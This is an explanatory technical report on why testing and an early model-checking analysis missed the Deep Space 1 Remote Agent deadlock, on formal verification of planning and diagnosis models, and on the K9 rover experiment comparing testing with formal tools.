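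## Why did the tests and the earlier analysis miss the fault?

A ground test could reveal the deadlock only if the processor switched threads in the few instructions after thread A made its comparison and before it went to sleep, and this never happened in testing before the flight. The 1997 analysis missed the fault because nobody had written the faulty code yet. Other explanations concern what the team chose to test, reread and change in the two years between the analysis and the flight, and the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

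### From workstation to spacecraft

The team tested Remote Agent on a series of testbeds, ground computers that each resembled the spacecraft more closely than the last. The table combines figures from Bernard and colleagues.

| Testbed | Make-up | Speed relative to spacecraft | Ready | Formal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIX | Workstations, team's own simulators | 35:1 | August 1997 | 269 of the planner alone, on each of six releases |
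| Babybed | PowerPC processor, team's own simulators | 7:1 | February 1998 | Over 300, on each of six releases |
| Radbed | Flight processor, team's own simulators | 1:1 | April 1998 | Shared the Babybed tests |
| Papabed | Flight processor, project's simulators | 1:1 | November 1998 | 10, run once |
| Hotbench | Flight processor, spare flight hardware | 1:1 | March 1999 | 10, on each of two releases |
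| DS1 Testbed | Flight processor, spare flight hardware | 1:1 | April 1999 | 2 |

The team's own simulators imitated little more than the flight software's messages and the delays before they arrived. This simplicity let them skip idle time, which the team called warping, and finish a six-day scenario in under an hour. On the Papabed and more realistic testbeds, the agent ran with the actual flight software and could not skip idle time. These machines belonged to the Deep Space 1 project, which had too few to meet demand. The team ran only ten tests in four weeks on one of them, the Hotbench.

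The team therefore tested many normal and faulty situations on the Babybeds and the Radbed, where an automated tool could run the whole suite in about a week. It tested the most likely and most damaging faults on the Papabed and found no bugs there. It reserved the two highest-fidelity testbeds for the planned scenarios and for safety and timing checks.

Nayak and colleagues explain that they expected results from the lower testbeds to hold on the higher ones because the agent communicated with the flight software through the same interfaces everywhere and the range of possible replies was the same. This is a good argument about what the messages contained, but it does not cover when they arrived, and the deadlock depended on that timing.

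### What a clean record could prove

Three published figures describe how much the agent had run on the ground without deadlocking, but they measure different things. Muscettola told the journalist McHale that the team had run the program about 3,000 times. Bernard and colleagues report thousands of races between the two threads, and one run could include many races because the threads repeat their exchange. Havelund and colleagues report over 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight system testbed.

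At least 1,832 formal test runs involved the executive. The rest of Muscettola's 3,000 runs must have been either informal runs during development or some of the 1,614 tests of the planner alone, which did not involve the executive's threads.

Take the 3,000 at face value, and suppose that each run had the same probability *p* of deadlocking, independently of the others. The probability that every run passes is then

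(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

This probability falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.001. A clean record would have been even less likely at any higher failure rate, so the team could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one run in a thousand would deadlock. For *n* clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence level is roughly 3/*n*.

The limit is much looser for the most realistic tests. The Papabed, the Hotbench and the DS1 Testbed together account for 32 formal runs, which are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9 percent per run. Informal runs on the Papabed would lower that figure, but the team did not publish their number. If deadlocks occur at a constant rate, the 300 hours without a deadlock cannot rule out a rate of one per 100 hours, which would give a 48-hour test a 38 percent chance of deadlocking.

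The agent deadlocked on the first of its two runs in space. Two runs are a tiny sample, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate still starts at 1.3 percent, more than ten times the upper limit from the 3,000 ground runs. Either the team was very unlucky or the flight differed from the ground tests in a way that made a deadlock more likely.

Bad luck is a better explanation than it appears from these numbers, because people examined this fault only after it had caused the deadlock. If the executive had contained fifty hidden faults, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a failure in a given run, the chance of at least one failure would have been about 5 percent, though nobody knows how many such faults there were.

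### Why the threads could run in a different order in space

Havelund and colleagues favor the other explanation, because the order in which threads run is highly sensitive to the operating system and the other tasks running. Every testbed that ran the whole agent used the spacecraft's operating system, VxWorks. But the Babybeds and the Radbed ran the team's simulators in place of the flight software, so the other tasks differed from those on the spacecraft.

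Most of the runs took place on Babybeds, where a faster processor reached each instruction sooner and simulated replies arrived after simulated delays. Warping also removed the long idle periods between events on a real spacecraft. The published Lisp fragment wraps the faulty wait in an operation called warp-safe. The name suggests special treatment for warping. If so, the wait may have behaved differently on the low-fidelity testbeds, but Havelund and colleagues do not explain the operation.

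The team also changed the way threads took turns. Lisp's thread scheduler had originally relied on a frequent external interrupt to wake it. Nayak and colleagues write that this violated the design principles of the flight software, so the team replaced it with a less frequent call that used the flight software's own timing services. Such a change shifts when one thread can interrupt another, so it could have made the deadlock more or less likely, but no published account connects the two.

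It is also doubtful that the test runs were independent. A simulator that returns the same replies after the same delays may lead the threads through the same order each time, so repeating a similar suite on six releases provides less new information than the same number of independent runs would. Every system-level test was also a variation on the planned scenarios. Bernard and colleagues mention that testing a thruster failure during a turn took at least six hours, because the first turn came about six hours into the scenario.

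There is strong evidence that testing could easily miss this fault and that flight timing differed from ground timing, but it does not identify which timing difference caused the deadlock. No published account reports that anyone recreated the flight's timing on a testbed and saw the executive deadlock. The reproduction over the weekend after the fault used a model.

A stricter test program might not have helped. Havelund and colleagues note that the agent, as an experiment, did not have to meet the testing standards for flight software. But in July 1997, a timing fault in the regular flight software of Mars Pathfinder caused system resets, and the mission lost data. According to Lowry, a high-priority process sometimes had to wait for a low-priority one, and a third process could start in the meantime and keep both from finishing until a watchdog timer restarted the system. Investigators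 judged that black-box testing, which observes only a program's inputs and outputs, could not have detected the fault.

The agent's testers knew that they could not test every case. Two months before the flight, Smith, Millar and colleagues (1999) wrote in *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy* that testing all paths through such software was not feasible. The reason they gave was the immense number of situations the agent might face, not the many thread orders possible in each one. They recommended testing selected scenarios and validating the models instead.

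### The analysis that ended too early

Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why the 1997 analysis did not extend to the rest of the executive. The group wanted to evaluate model checking, and had neither the assignment nor the resources to validate the whole agent. When the analysis ended, the programmers had also not yet written the part that later failed.

More effort in spring 1997 could not have found the error, because the code containing it did not yet exist. Bernard and colleagues comment that subtle timing bugs can stay hidden for years, but this one was at most two years old when it caused the deadlock in 1999.

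The statement about the code's age comes from the analysts, who had an obvious stake in it. But they had worked with both versions of the executive, and no other account contradicts them. They do not say when in those two years the code was added. If it was added late, some of the six tested releases did not contain the fault, and even fewer of the 3,000 runs could have revealed it.

Nobody repeated the analysis on the finished executive. Model checking was still a research project in a neighboring group, and the sources contain no record of anyone proposing to use it again before the flight, or rejecting the idea.

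### An old mistake in new code

By mid-1997 the executive's programmers knew that a thread could miss a signal between testing a counter and going to sleep, and they knew the remedy. Neither Havelund and colleagues nor the developers' own reports mention a search for the same pattern in code written afterward, though there may have been one that nobody recorded. Every other wait of this kind did have a critical section around it, which could be the result of such a search but could equally have been the programmers' normal practice.

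In an interview for the CoRecursive podcast episode *LISP in Space*, ESL's developer, Ron Garret, says he hired a programmer to write some of the executive's code and gave him very little guidance. The programmer could not get the behavior he needed from ESL's constructs, so he went outside ESL and bypassed its protection against deadlocks. Garret blames himself for never making clear that this was not allowed.

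Garret gave the interview long after the flight, and some of it is wrong. He remembers a signal taking an hour to travel to the probe and back, but at the distance JPL gave, the round trip took about 13 minutes. He also remembers the team freeing the agent so that it could continue its scenario, whereas the accounts from 1999 agree that controllers halted the run. His account of his own poor supervision is more trustworthy because he had no reason to invent it.

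The published code gives him some support. The faulty loop reads its counter under the name esl::event-count. In Lisp, a double colon gives access to names that a package has not made public, so the programmer seems to have used ESL's internals directly. This is only a hint, because the double colon also works for public names. The 1997 daemon used the same counters, but it was part of the core services that ESL provided.

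Havelund and colleagues thank ESL's developer for responding to their error reports. If Garret's account is right, this developer supervised the programmer, so the supervisor had read about the daemon's mistake, but the programmer may never have heard of it.

Garret also remembers the 1997 work as a "formal proof" that ESL's guarantees held, and says it made the team very confident. The work did not prove this, because the model satisfied neither of the properties the analysts checked. Havelund (2001) describes the result as five errors in the implementation of ESL. If colleagues shared Garret's impression, the analysis may have discouraged them from looking further, but his recollection is the only evidence for this.

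### Tests that aimed at the domain models

The team chose tests that exercised the domain models, and tested the engines only as a side effect. It reasoned that an engine that had worked for years with many different models was probably sound, while the models for Deep Space 1 were new. Bernard and colleagues still consider this a reasonable use of limited resources, but admit that it did not suit newer engine code, such as the faulty loop.

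They list 580 problem reports filed between April 1997 and April 1999:

| Part of the system | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 233 | 40% |
| Executive | 100 | 17% |
| Livingstone | 85 | 15% |
| System | 77 | 13% |
| Simulator | 30 | 5% |
| RAX Manager | 22 | 4% |
| Communication | 22 | 4% |
| Others | 11 | 2% |

Few of the reports on the three main components concerned their engines. Most of the reports on the executive arose from connecting it to the planner and Livingstone, and the next largest group concerned its models. A negligible number concerned ESL.

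Before the flight, a manager could not have told from these figures alone whether the engines were sound or the tests rarely stressed them. For the Babybeds and the Radbed, Bernard and colleagues describe 54 tests designed for the planner, 110 for Livingstone and 20 for the whole agent. They mention no separate set for the executive, which the team tested by running the other components' tests.

The team was also still filing problem reports as often as before, which gave little reason to believe that few problems remained. It filed 91 in the last four months, or about 23 a month, roughly the same as its average over the preceding 21 months. The rate held steady partly because the agent had only recently begun to run with the real flight software. It had reached the high-fidelity testbeds late, and the team had to finish integrating it there in half the normal time.

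The bug counts are uncertain. Nayak and colleagues report more than 800 bugs found in six months on the low-fidelity testbeds, while Havelund and colleagues report 100 to 200 over 18 months. Developers fixed many bugs during integration without filing a report, which may explain some of the difference. None of the sources reports how many of these bugs were races.

More tests of the executive might still have missed this fault, because they too would have left the timing of thread switches to chance. The choice of tests contributed less directly, by leaving no one responsible for showing that the executive's waiting and signaling code worked.

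### Change control

The board that rejected 18 of the 66 changes proposed from January 1999 onward probably had no effect on the deadlock before the flight, because the fault had never appeared and no source mentions a request to repair it. The board's members examined specific lines of code, but only those that someone wanted to change.

If somebody had noticed the missing critical section that spring, the board's decision on whether to fix it could have mattered. The board had grown reluctant to change tested software, but there would have been a strong argument for a fix, because the two threads had to communicate in any scenario and so restricting the scenario could not have avoided the race.

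Bernard and colleagues propose making late corrections more practical with tools that work out which tests a change affects and a way to send only the changed parts of a model to the spacecraft.

### What the team concluded

The developers' main lesson was that the basic system (the engines, the interfaces between them and the ground tools) should be thoroughly validated before anyone builds models on top of it. They recommended a comprehensive test plan, with formal methods where appropriate. For concurrent programs like the executive, they called formally validating the engine's logic "a much better approach" than testing the engine and models as a unit.

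They return to the point when they answer David Lehman, the Deep Space 1 project manager. In 1997 he asked how anyone could test flight software with the Remote Agent added, when flight software was already hard to test alone. They reply that the bug shows the engines need more attention, and that the expense is worthwhile because later missions can reuse the engines.

This economic argument holds only if the engines stay the same. By the time of the report, the team had already rewritten the planner and Livingstone in C++ and intended to rewrite the executive in C. A proof about the Lisp executive would not have carried over to the C version, particularly for a fault that depended on how threads wait and wake. Lowry warns that even unchanged software may be unsafe in a new setting. The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself in 1996 after code reused from Ariane 4 could not represent its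 greater horizontal velocity.

The team also wanted a graphical tool for building new scenarios, so that testers could reach the part that interested them without running each scenario from the beginning. This would have allowed more varied tests and perhaps more varied timing. The team's lessons do not include searching new code for known kinds of error.

### Would a second analysis have caught it?

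The code did not exist in the spring of 1997, so extending the analysis would have meant returning to the executive in 1998 or early 1999. Havelund and colleagues say only that a wider effort "might have spotted the error".

SPIN could probably have found the new fault if analysts had modeled the subsystem that failed. It had found the same mistake in the daemon without any hint that it was there, and the new fault involved just two threads and two events, so a model containing it could be very small. The first analysis modeled 3,000 lines in 12 person-weeks. At that pace, the 10,000-line subsystem would have taken 40 person-weeks, and at the slower pace that Lowry gives for 1997, about 67. Three analysts could have finished in three to five months.

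But the analysts would have had to simplify that subsystem without knowing which details mattered. PROMELA lets a process wait until a condition becomes true, and treats the test and the wait as one step. An analyst who used this feature to keep the model small would have removed the gap between the test and the wait, and the model could not then have shown the deadlock. In 1997 the analysts had modeled the daemon's test and its wait as separate steps.

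Choosing which property to check would also have been harder. SPIN's automatic deadlock check looks for states in which no process can move, which was enough for the weekend model because it contained little besides the two threads. In flight, the executive could still accept commands from the ground while the plan was stuck. In a fuller model, some process could therefore have kept moving, and the automatic check would then have missed the deadlock. The analysts would have needed to state a requirement such as "every activity that starts eventually ends", much like the abort property they had checked in 1997.

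Timing would also have been a problem. The executive's models and interface code were still changing between February and April 1999, so an early check might have come before the faulty loop was written, and a late one would have left little time to act on the result.

A full analysis in late 1998 would probably have had a fair chance of finding the fault if the analysts had kept the details of the waiting code. Searching for the known mistake would have taken less effort and been more likely to work. The counters and the wait operation had distinctive names, so a programmer could have listed every place in the executive that used them and checked each for a critical section.

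## Can a planner's model of the spacecraft be verified formally?

Engineers can prove that a planner's domain model has certain properties, but so far they have done this mostly for small models or simplified versions of large ones. No proof can show that the model describes the real spacecraft correctly. After checking the executive in 1997, the group at Ames tried model checking on the planner's modeling language and on Livingstone's models. None of this work covered the domain model used in flight, which the team checked by testing plans.

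### One requirement and three ways to break it

Suppose a spacecraft must never thrust while it is turning. An onboard planner could break this requirement because the domain model lacks the rule, or because a bug in the planning engine lets through a plan that violates it. Even if the engine follows the model exactly, the model could allow ten minutes for a turn that takes twenty. The spacecraft would then still be turning when it was scheduled to be pointing steadily.

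These failures call for different kinds of evidence. Engineers can write both the domain model and the requirements in a formal notation, so whether the model entails the requirements is a question of logic. To check that the engine follows the model, engineers can try to prove the program correct, or they can check each plan it produces. Only measurement and expert review can show whether the model describes the spacecraft accurately.

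Simmons, Pecheur and Srinivasan (2000), in *Towards Automatic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, divide the problem in nearly the same way, into the interpreter of a special-purpose language, the programs that engineers write in that language, and how those programs interact with their surroundings. They worked only on the programs. In their view, the designers of an interpreter can verify it once for all its users, while modeling the surroundings is very complex and poorly understood.

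Checking whether a domain model entails a requirement amounts to a planning problem. The requirement fails if some plan obeys the model but violates the requirement, so a proof has to show that no such plan exists. Smith and colleagues thought this was almost certainly undecidable in general, but they gave no proof. Even if they were right, a particular model might be easy to check.

Later results for another kind of planning language show that an algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists if time is continuous and no action may overlap with a copy of itself. Under these conditions, the problem is no harder than planning without time. Allowing such overlap makes the problem much harder, and it becomes undecidable under one common rule for separating conflicting actions.

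### "Thrusting only while pointing" as a timed automaton

Planning rules contain many durations, which SPIN cannot represent. In *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*, Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund therefore translated the planner's language into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, for UPPAAL, a model checker that handles time. A state can have an invariant, which limits how long the machine may stay there. A transition can have a guard, a condition that must hold before the machine takes it, and can also reset clocks or change shared variables.

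The translation turns each timeline into an automaton and each value on the timeline into a state. A token's maximum duration becomes an invariant on the state, and its minimum duration becomes a guard on the transition out of the state. If one token must begin exactly when another ends, the algorithm connects the two automata with a channel, which forces them to change state at the same time.

The rule that the engine thrusts only during constant pointing needs two timelines. The simplified version below measures time in minutes and has only one thrust direction. The shared variable `steady` is 1 while the probe points steadily, and `firing` is 1 while the engine thrusts.

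```
Attitude (clock a), starts in pointing with steady = 1
    pointing  -> turning     if firing = 0;   set a = 0, steady = 0
    turning   -> pointing    if a >= 5;       set steady = 1
    may stay in turning only while a <= 20

Engine (clock e), starts in standby with firing = 0
    standby   -> thrusting   if steady = 1;   set e = 0, firing = 1
    thrusting -> standby     if e >= 10;      set firing = 0
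    may stay in thrusting only while e <= 720
```

The conditions `firing = 0` and `steady = 1` together express the rule. The query for UPPAAL is:

A[] (Engine.thrusting imply Attitude.pointing)

"A" means "in every run" and the brackets mean "at every moment". The two automata have four combinations of states, and the query checks that one of them, turning and thrusting together, never occurs. The condition `steady = 1` prevents the engine from starting during a turn, and `firing = 0` prevents a turn from starting while the engine thrusts, so the automata never reach that combination and the property holds.

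If the engineers forget the rule, both conditions disappear and the checker can produce a counterexample like this one:

| Minute | Attitude | Engine | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pointing | Standby | Initial state |
| 0 | Turning | Standby | The probe begins a turn |
| 3 | Turning | Thrusting | The engine starts in the middle of the turn |

Omitting half of the rule is a subtler mistake. Suppose the model still requires the probe to be pointing when thrusting starts, but no longer stops it from turning away afterward. The engine can then start at minute 0 and still be running when the probe begins a turn at minute 30. A reviewer who checked only the start of each thrusting period would miss the error.

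A clock can take infinitely many values, so UPPAAL stores bounds on the clocks and on the differences between them. A single record such as 0 ≤ *a* ≤ 20 can cover every moment of a turn.

A checker must account for time to find faults like the three-way conflict that the planner's testers found by luck. With a 30-minute engine startup, a 60-minute turn and imaging due in 80 minutes, a checker that ignores time finds no problem, because startup, thrusting, turning and imaging can happen in that order. In a timed model, startup and the turn alone take 90 minutes. Checking whether the probe can start its engine, thrust and turn to the asteroid by minute 80 would therefore reveal the conflict.

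### From a toy robot to a model of mission size

Penix, Pecheur and Havelund made the first attempt to model-check the planner's language in 1998, using a small model of an autonomous robot. They translated the model by hand for three model checkers, leaving out its timing information. According to Pecheur, they found several flaws that testing had missed. SMV, a checker from Carnegie Mellon University, took 0.05 seconds, while SPIN and Murphi each took about 30 seconds. In planner models, many states can follow any given state. SPIN and Murphi had to list these states one by one, but SMV could describe groups of them with compact formulas.

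Khatib and colleagues restored the timing, but their published example, in which a rover fetches a rock, is even simpler than a robot's full model. It has two timelines, with six values in total, and six compatibilities, while the planner's flight model had 18 timelines and 48 compatibilities.

The rover may wait up to 10 time units at its spacecraft, takes 5 to 20 to reach the rock, and takes 3 to 9 to pick it up. The planner produced a plan in which the rover has the rock after 8 to 39 units, the sums of those limits. The researchers used UPPAAL to check whether any run reaches a state in which the rover has the rock. It found one whose states matched the plan's tokens. A planner's goal can thus serve as a query for a model checker, and the run that satisfies the query corresponds to a plan.

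The method did not scale to the flight model. Khatib and colleagues write that complete planning models are "much too complex for a complete translation", so someone would first have to build smaller, abstract models. That would reintroduce unproven simplifications, the main weakness of the 1997 analysis. Their algorithm also covered only part of the planner's language.

Havelund, Groce and colleagues later checked a mission-size model for a different planner, ASPEN, and described the work in *Automated Testing of Planning Models*. ASPEN was developed at JPL and was commanding the satellite Earth Observing-1. Its model had about 7,300 lines and well over 100 activities, and a tool called MAP translated it into about 4,000 lines of PROMELA. The satellite's two imaging instruments shared a data recorder, and the model's designers worried that one activity might read from the recorder while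 another was writing to it.

SPIN explored 2.5 billion states without finding such a conflict, which took 2.6 days on one processor and 8 hours on eight. To search so many states, the researchers used bit-state hashing, which stores only a few bits for each state. Two different states can set the same bits, and SPIN then wrongly treats the later one as already visited and does not search beyond it. The search was therefore incomplete. The paper's abstract describes verifying the absence of unsafe plans "with high probability", but the paper does not calculate that probability.

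MAP also left out durations and real numbers. Havelund and colleagues argue that many useful properties, such as the one about the recorder, do not depend on time. Ignoring durations lets SPIN try orders of events that the real durations would exclude, which can cause false alarms but cannot by itself hide a conflict. The other simplifications might hide one, including the replacements that users had to write by hand for any C++ functions the model called.

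The same paper uses a smaller model to show how the method exposes mistakes. In the model, a rover drills a hole, sends its results to a spacecraft and recharges its battery when necessary. The researchers asked SPIN to prove that no run ends with the results being sent, so that any counterexample would be a plan. In the first counterexample, the rover sent its results before drilling, because the model did not require the data buffer to be full first.

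After they corrected this, SPIN found no plan. The battery started with 75 units and a recharge added 25, but drilling used 70 and sending used 30. That left nothing, and the model required at least 10 units to remain. Raising the initial charge to 85 and the battery's capacity from 100 to 110 solved the problem. ASPEN would have been less informative here. It follows rules of thumb instead of searching every possibility, so a plan may exist even when ASPEN finds none.

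### Counterexamples that no planner would produce

A planner returns only runs that achieve its goal, but a model checker explores every run that the model permits. Shrinah and Eder (2018) point out in *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* that a checker can therefore report violations that a sound planner would never produce.

Suppose a rover's model allows it to drive into a crater it cannot leave. A checker looking for unsafe positions would report this run. But if the rover's goal is to bring a sample back to its lander, no correct plan can include the crater, because the rover could not return from there. An engineer who adds a rule to exclude the run may waste effort or also rule out good plans.

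Shrinah and Eder propose including the goal in the check, so that a run counts as a counterexample only if it also achieves the goal. The result then holds only for the goals checked, whereas an unconstrained check that finds no violations covers all goals. This is a serious limitation for an onboard planner like the Remote Agent's, whose operators could change its goals by radio.

### Livingstone's models and the number 10⁵⁰

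Livingstone's models were easier to check in full because they contain no durations and describe quantities in a few rough categories, such as off, low, nominal or high for the flow through a valve. Pecheur and Simmons's *From Livingstone to SMV* describes a program of about 4,000 lines that translates these models for SMV. The program also translates counterexamples back into the terms of the original model, so the engineer who built it doesn't have to learn SMV's language.

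SPIN visits states one at a time, but SMV works with logical formulas that each represent a set of states. The formula "Valve 1 is closed" covers every state in which that valve is closed, whatever the rest of the system is doing. SMV starts with a formula for the initial states, computes a formula for the states reachable in one step, and repeats this until no new states appear. It stores the formulas compactly as binary decision diagrams, but in the worst case these still grow exponentially with the size of the system.

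SMV could process a Livingstone model with about 10⁵⁰ states in under a minute. The model described a plant for making rocket propellant from the atmosphere of Mars. Pecheur (2001) gives 7.16 × 10⁵⁵ states, presumably for a later version. In the long search of the satellite model, SPIN had covered about 11,000 states per second on one processor. At that rate, it would take about 10⁴⁶ seconds to visit 10⁵⁰ states individually.

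However, the model was easier to check than its number of states suggests. Any component could fail and almost any command could arrive at any moment, so the model branched enormously, but every state of the plant was at most three transitions from the start. SMV could therefore cover them all in a few rounds of calculation. The planner's models also branch widely, but their timing rules tie activities together over hours or days.

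A component in such a model can always fail, so something can always happen and there was no point in looking for deadlocks. Pecheur and Simmons looked mainly for rules that contradicted one another or left gaps. Suppose one rule opens a closed valve when it receives the command "open", and another keeps it closed whenever its power is off. If the command arrives while the power is off, the valve has to be open and closed at once. Exactly one rule must apply in every case, and the translator can generate this requirement automatically.

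Engineers could also ask whether the system can recover from a fault, or how likely a combination of faults is. The translator represents a fault probability of 10⁻³ as 3 and 10⁻² as 2. SMV adds these to get 5, which gives an estimated probability of 10⁻⁵ that both faults occur, assuming they are independent. Pecheur and Simmons present this as a rough method that cannot replace a precise calculation.

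The Livingstone model for Deep Space 1 had several thousand lines. With the translator, the researchers checked that its rules were consistent and complete and that each mode of each component was reachable. They found several minor bugs, although the model had already been tested extensively. In models of two mobile robots that had been tested little, Simmons and colleagues found several significant bugs, including contradictory rules and modes that a component could never enter. The difference suggests that testing had already removed most of the serious mistakes from the spacecraft's model, and that the tool would have been more useful earlier. But the comparison covers only three models, written by different people for different machines.

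Checking that the model is consistent does little to establish whether Livingstone can diagnose faults correctly. SMV can show that the sensors provide too little information to tell two faults apart, as when the probe's drift did not indicate which of two thruster valves had stuck. Even when the information is sufficient, SMV cannot show that Livingstone will reach the right diagnosis, because that also depends on Livingstone's engine.

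### The engine behind the model

Pecheur and Simmons assume that the engine works. They compare it to a compiler, which programmers trust without checking it again for every program. An engine uses a few well-documented algorithms and changes little from one mission to the next, so its designers can verify it once. Pecheur considers theorem proving better suited to this than model checking. In theorem proving, an expert guides a program through a general mathematical proof, which can cover inputs of any size.

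Another reason for leaving the engine out was the number of states it would add. A complete model would combine a component that issues commands, the spacecraft and Livingstone's memory of past states. Pecheur estimates 10 to 100 states for the command component, 10⁵⁵ for the spacecraft and 10⁵⁵ⁿ for Livingstone, where *n* grows with the history it keeps. With *n* = 3, Livingstone alone would have 10¹⁶⁵ states.

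The Remote Agent's record does not justify trusting its engines as much as a compiler, since testers found bugs in the planner's engine and the deadlock came from the executive's engine. People trust a compiler because many users have run it on many programs, but few missions had used these engines.

In a 2000 paper on planning in interplanetary space, Jónsson, Morris and colleagues reported that the planner's procedure was formally well defined and could be proved complete, meaning that it can find a plan whenever one exists, given unlimited time. In flight the planner had a time limit, so it could still fail to find a plan that existed. A proof about the procedure also does not guarantee that the Lisp program implemented it correctly.

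Frank and Jónsson's *Constraint-based Attribute and Interval Planning* describes a related approach to planning and bases it on first-order logic. This kind of work gives a domain model an exact meaning, which is needed to define what it means for an engine to respect the model and to prove that it does.

Comparing the engine with an independent program is less demanding. Khatib and colleagues suggest giving the same problem to both the planner and UPPAAL. If UPPAAL finds a run that reaches the goal but the planner finds no plan, the planner's search may be missing solutions, or the translation may be wrong. They demonstrated the correspondence only on the rover and rock example.

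Pecheur proposes "analytic testing", which runs the real engine in a simulator. A test driver controls which faults occur and the order in which components run, and it works through the possibilities systematically, as a model checker would. This avoids translation errors, but running real code takes far more computing time than searching a model, so testers must concentrate on a few scenarios. NASA later built such a tool for Livingstone and applied it to the propulsion system of a prototype space vehicle.

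### Proofs that a computer can check

If a model checker reports that no unsafe plan exists, the user has to trust both the checker and the program that translated the planning problem. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, greatly reduce how much software the user must trust. Like Khatib and colleagues, they translate a planning problem with durations into timed automata, but they have proved their translation program correct in Isabelle/HOL, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

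An ordinary, efficient model checker then searches the automata. If it finds no plan, it produces a certificate, which is checked by a separate program that has also been proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. If a bug caused the model checker to miss a plan, the certificate would fail this check.

In the thrusting example, a certificate could list three combinations: pointing with the engine on standby, turning with the engine on standby, and pointing while thrusting. The certificate checker would confirm that the initial combination is on the list, that every permitted transition from a listed combination leads to a listed combination, and that turning while thrusting is absent. This check wouldn't depend on how the model checker had found the list. A real certificate also has to account for the clocks.

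Such a certificate could address a weakness in the method of Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat, where a planner may fail to find a plan that breaks a flight rule only because its search missed one. The certificate would still cover only the problem the engineers posed. An onboard planner may have to start from many states, so the engineers would need either many certificates or one problem general enough to include all those states.

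Checking finished plans is a more modest task. In 2018, Abdulaziz and Lammich published a plan validator, a program that determines whether a plan solves a given problem, which they had proved correct in Isabelle/HOL. The proof addresses a difficulty Feather had with the Remote Agent's plan checker, where mistakes that made it accept a bad plan were hard to notice. But the validator handles a standard language for planning without durations, so it could not have checked the Remote Agent's plans. Like Feather's checker, it also checks one plan at a time and cannot show in advance that the next one will be sound.

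Plans like the Remote Agent's raise a further problem because they give ranges of times and leave the executive to choose within them. Suppose a turn takes between 5 and 20 minutes, and imaging must begin exactly 15 minutes after the turn starts. The plan works if the turn takes 12 minutes but fails if it takes 18, and the executive cannot control how long it takes. Researchers have translated such plans into timed game automata, in which the executive controls some events and the spacecraft or its surroundings control the others. A model checker then looks for a strategy that lets the executive complete the plan whatever the spacecraft or its surroundings do, but no such strategy exists in this example.

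### Whether the model is true

A formal check can show that a model is wrong, for example by finding two rules that together require a valve to be open and closed at the same time. But a consistent and complete model can still describe the hardware incorrectly.

In the planner's model, thrusting used 2,416 watts. Suppose engineers had proved from this model that no plan could exceed the power available from the solar panels, but the engine actually drew 2,600 watts. The proof would still be valid, yet a plan that obeyed the model could overload the power supply. Engineers would have to measure the engine's consumption to discover the error. They could compare the planner's model with a more detailed model of the spacecraft, but they would then have to check whether that model was accurate.

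During the second flight run, the message confirming an ion engine command never reached the agent. A proof that assumed messages are always delivered would not have covered this case.

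## Do formal tools find more faults than testing in software that executes plans?

In a controlled experiment at Ames, formal tools found deadlocks and a race that testing missed, but their advantage on other kinds of fault was less clear. *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software* (Brat, Drusinsky and colleagues, 2004) describes how eight people spent nearly 400 hours looking for bugs in the executive of K9, an experimental Mars rover.

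### The K9 rover experiment

The K9 rover's executive did much the same job as the Remote Agent's. It received plans, carried out their tasks, and monitored conditions that had to hold before, during or after each task. In one sample plan with two drives, the second had to start within 10 seconds of the end of the first. Separate threads kept time, sent commands to the rover and monitored a database of the rover's state. They alerted the main thread to changes that might affect the plan.

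The executive had about 35,000 lines of C++, of which 9,600 did the core work. The tools could not process C++, so the researchers produced a Java version of 7,300 lines and a C version of 4,500, with simple stand-ins for some parts. They then put back 12 bugs that the developers had already fixed. One bug served as a training example, and another was unreachable. The other ten were four deadlocks, five errors in handling plans and one data race, in which two threads can use a variable at the same time and at least one changes it.

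Four pairs of people each used a different method:

- The testers ran plans and compared the rover's actions with what the plans required.
- The runtime analysis pair used JPaX, which looks for signs of possible deadlocks and races in a single run, and DBRover, which checks a run against written requirements.
- The model checking pair used the second version of Java PathFinder.
- The static analysis pair used PolySpace Verifier, a commercial tool that examines C code without running it.

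After three days of training, the pairs received three successive versions of the program, each with seven seeded bugs, and had 16 hours for each version. Brat and colleagues describe the results for three of the deadlocks and the race individually:

| Seeded fault | Testing | Runtime analysis | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deadlock | Found | Found | Found |
| Subtler deadlock | Missed | Found | Found |
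| Most complex deadlock | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Data race | Missed | Found in all three versions | Found in the last version only |

The testers missed three of these four faults even though they had concentrated on concurrency. They had run the program on two operating systems and two Java virtual machines to try to provoke different thread orders.

Testing also found fewer of the seeded plan errors than either of the other two methods. It missed two that arose from malformed plans. The testers had written malformed plans on purpose but had not worked through the combinations systematically.

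Runtime analysis did best on plan errors, but only partly because of the tools. DBRover could check a requirement such as "the second drive starts within 10 seconds of the end of the first", which SPIN could not have expressed in 1997. But the pair had to write new formulas for each plan, and for short plans they found it quicker to read the program's output, as the testers did. One of them also came to know the code about as well as its developer.

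The static analysis pair worked on different code with different bugs, so their results cannot be compared with the others. Their tool, PolySpace, marked operations as safe, faulty, unreachable or uncertain. The pair had so many uncertain operations to review that they overlooked some obvious errors and reported many false ones. A long analysis typically took eight hours, and one took 23. The pair did find four real errors of a kind the tool could not detect, by reading the code closely to settle the uncertain cases.

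### Eighteen bugs that nobody had planted

The participants also reported 18 bugs the researchers had not known about, three of them deadlocks. The methods ranked differently on these bugs. Testing and runtime analysis found many of them, while model checking found only two, both of which another pair also found. The testers found two of the deadlocks by changing thread priorities and inserting pauses into the program.

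Brat and colleagues left the unplanned bugs out of their comparison because they often could not tell whether two reports described the same fault. That was reasonable, but it means the result in favor of model checking is based on ten seeded bugs, even though there were more unplanned ones.

The experiment also had only two people per method, so it could not separate the effects of the methods from those of the people using them. The researchers assigned participants to the methods they knew best, and the researchers themselves included developers of Java PathFinder, JPaX and DBRover. They acknowledge that their results do not generalize. But the seeded bugs came from the project's own records, so the project's developers had already found them once, probably by ordinary means. This should have favored testing, so its poor result on the deadlocks is stronger evidence against it.

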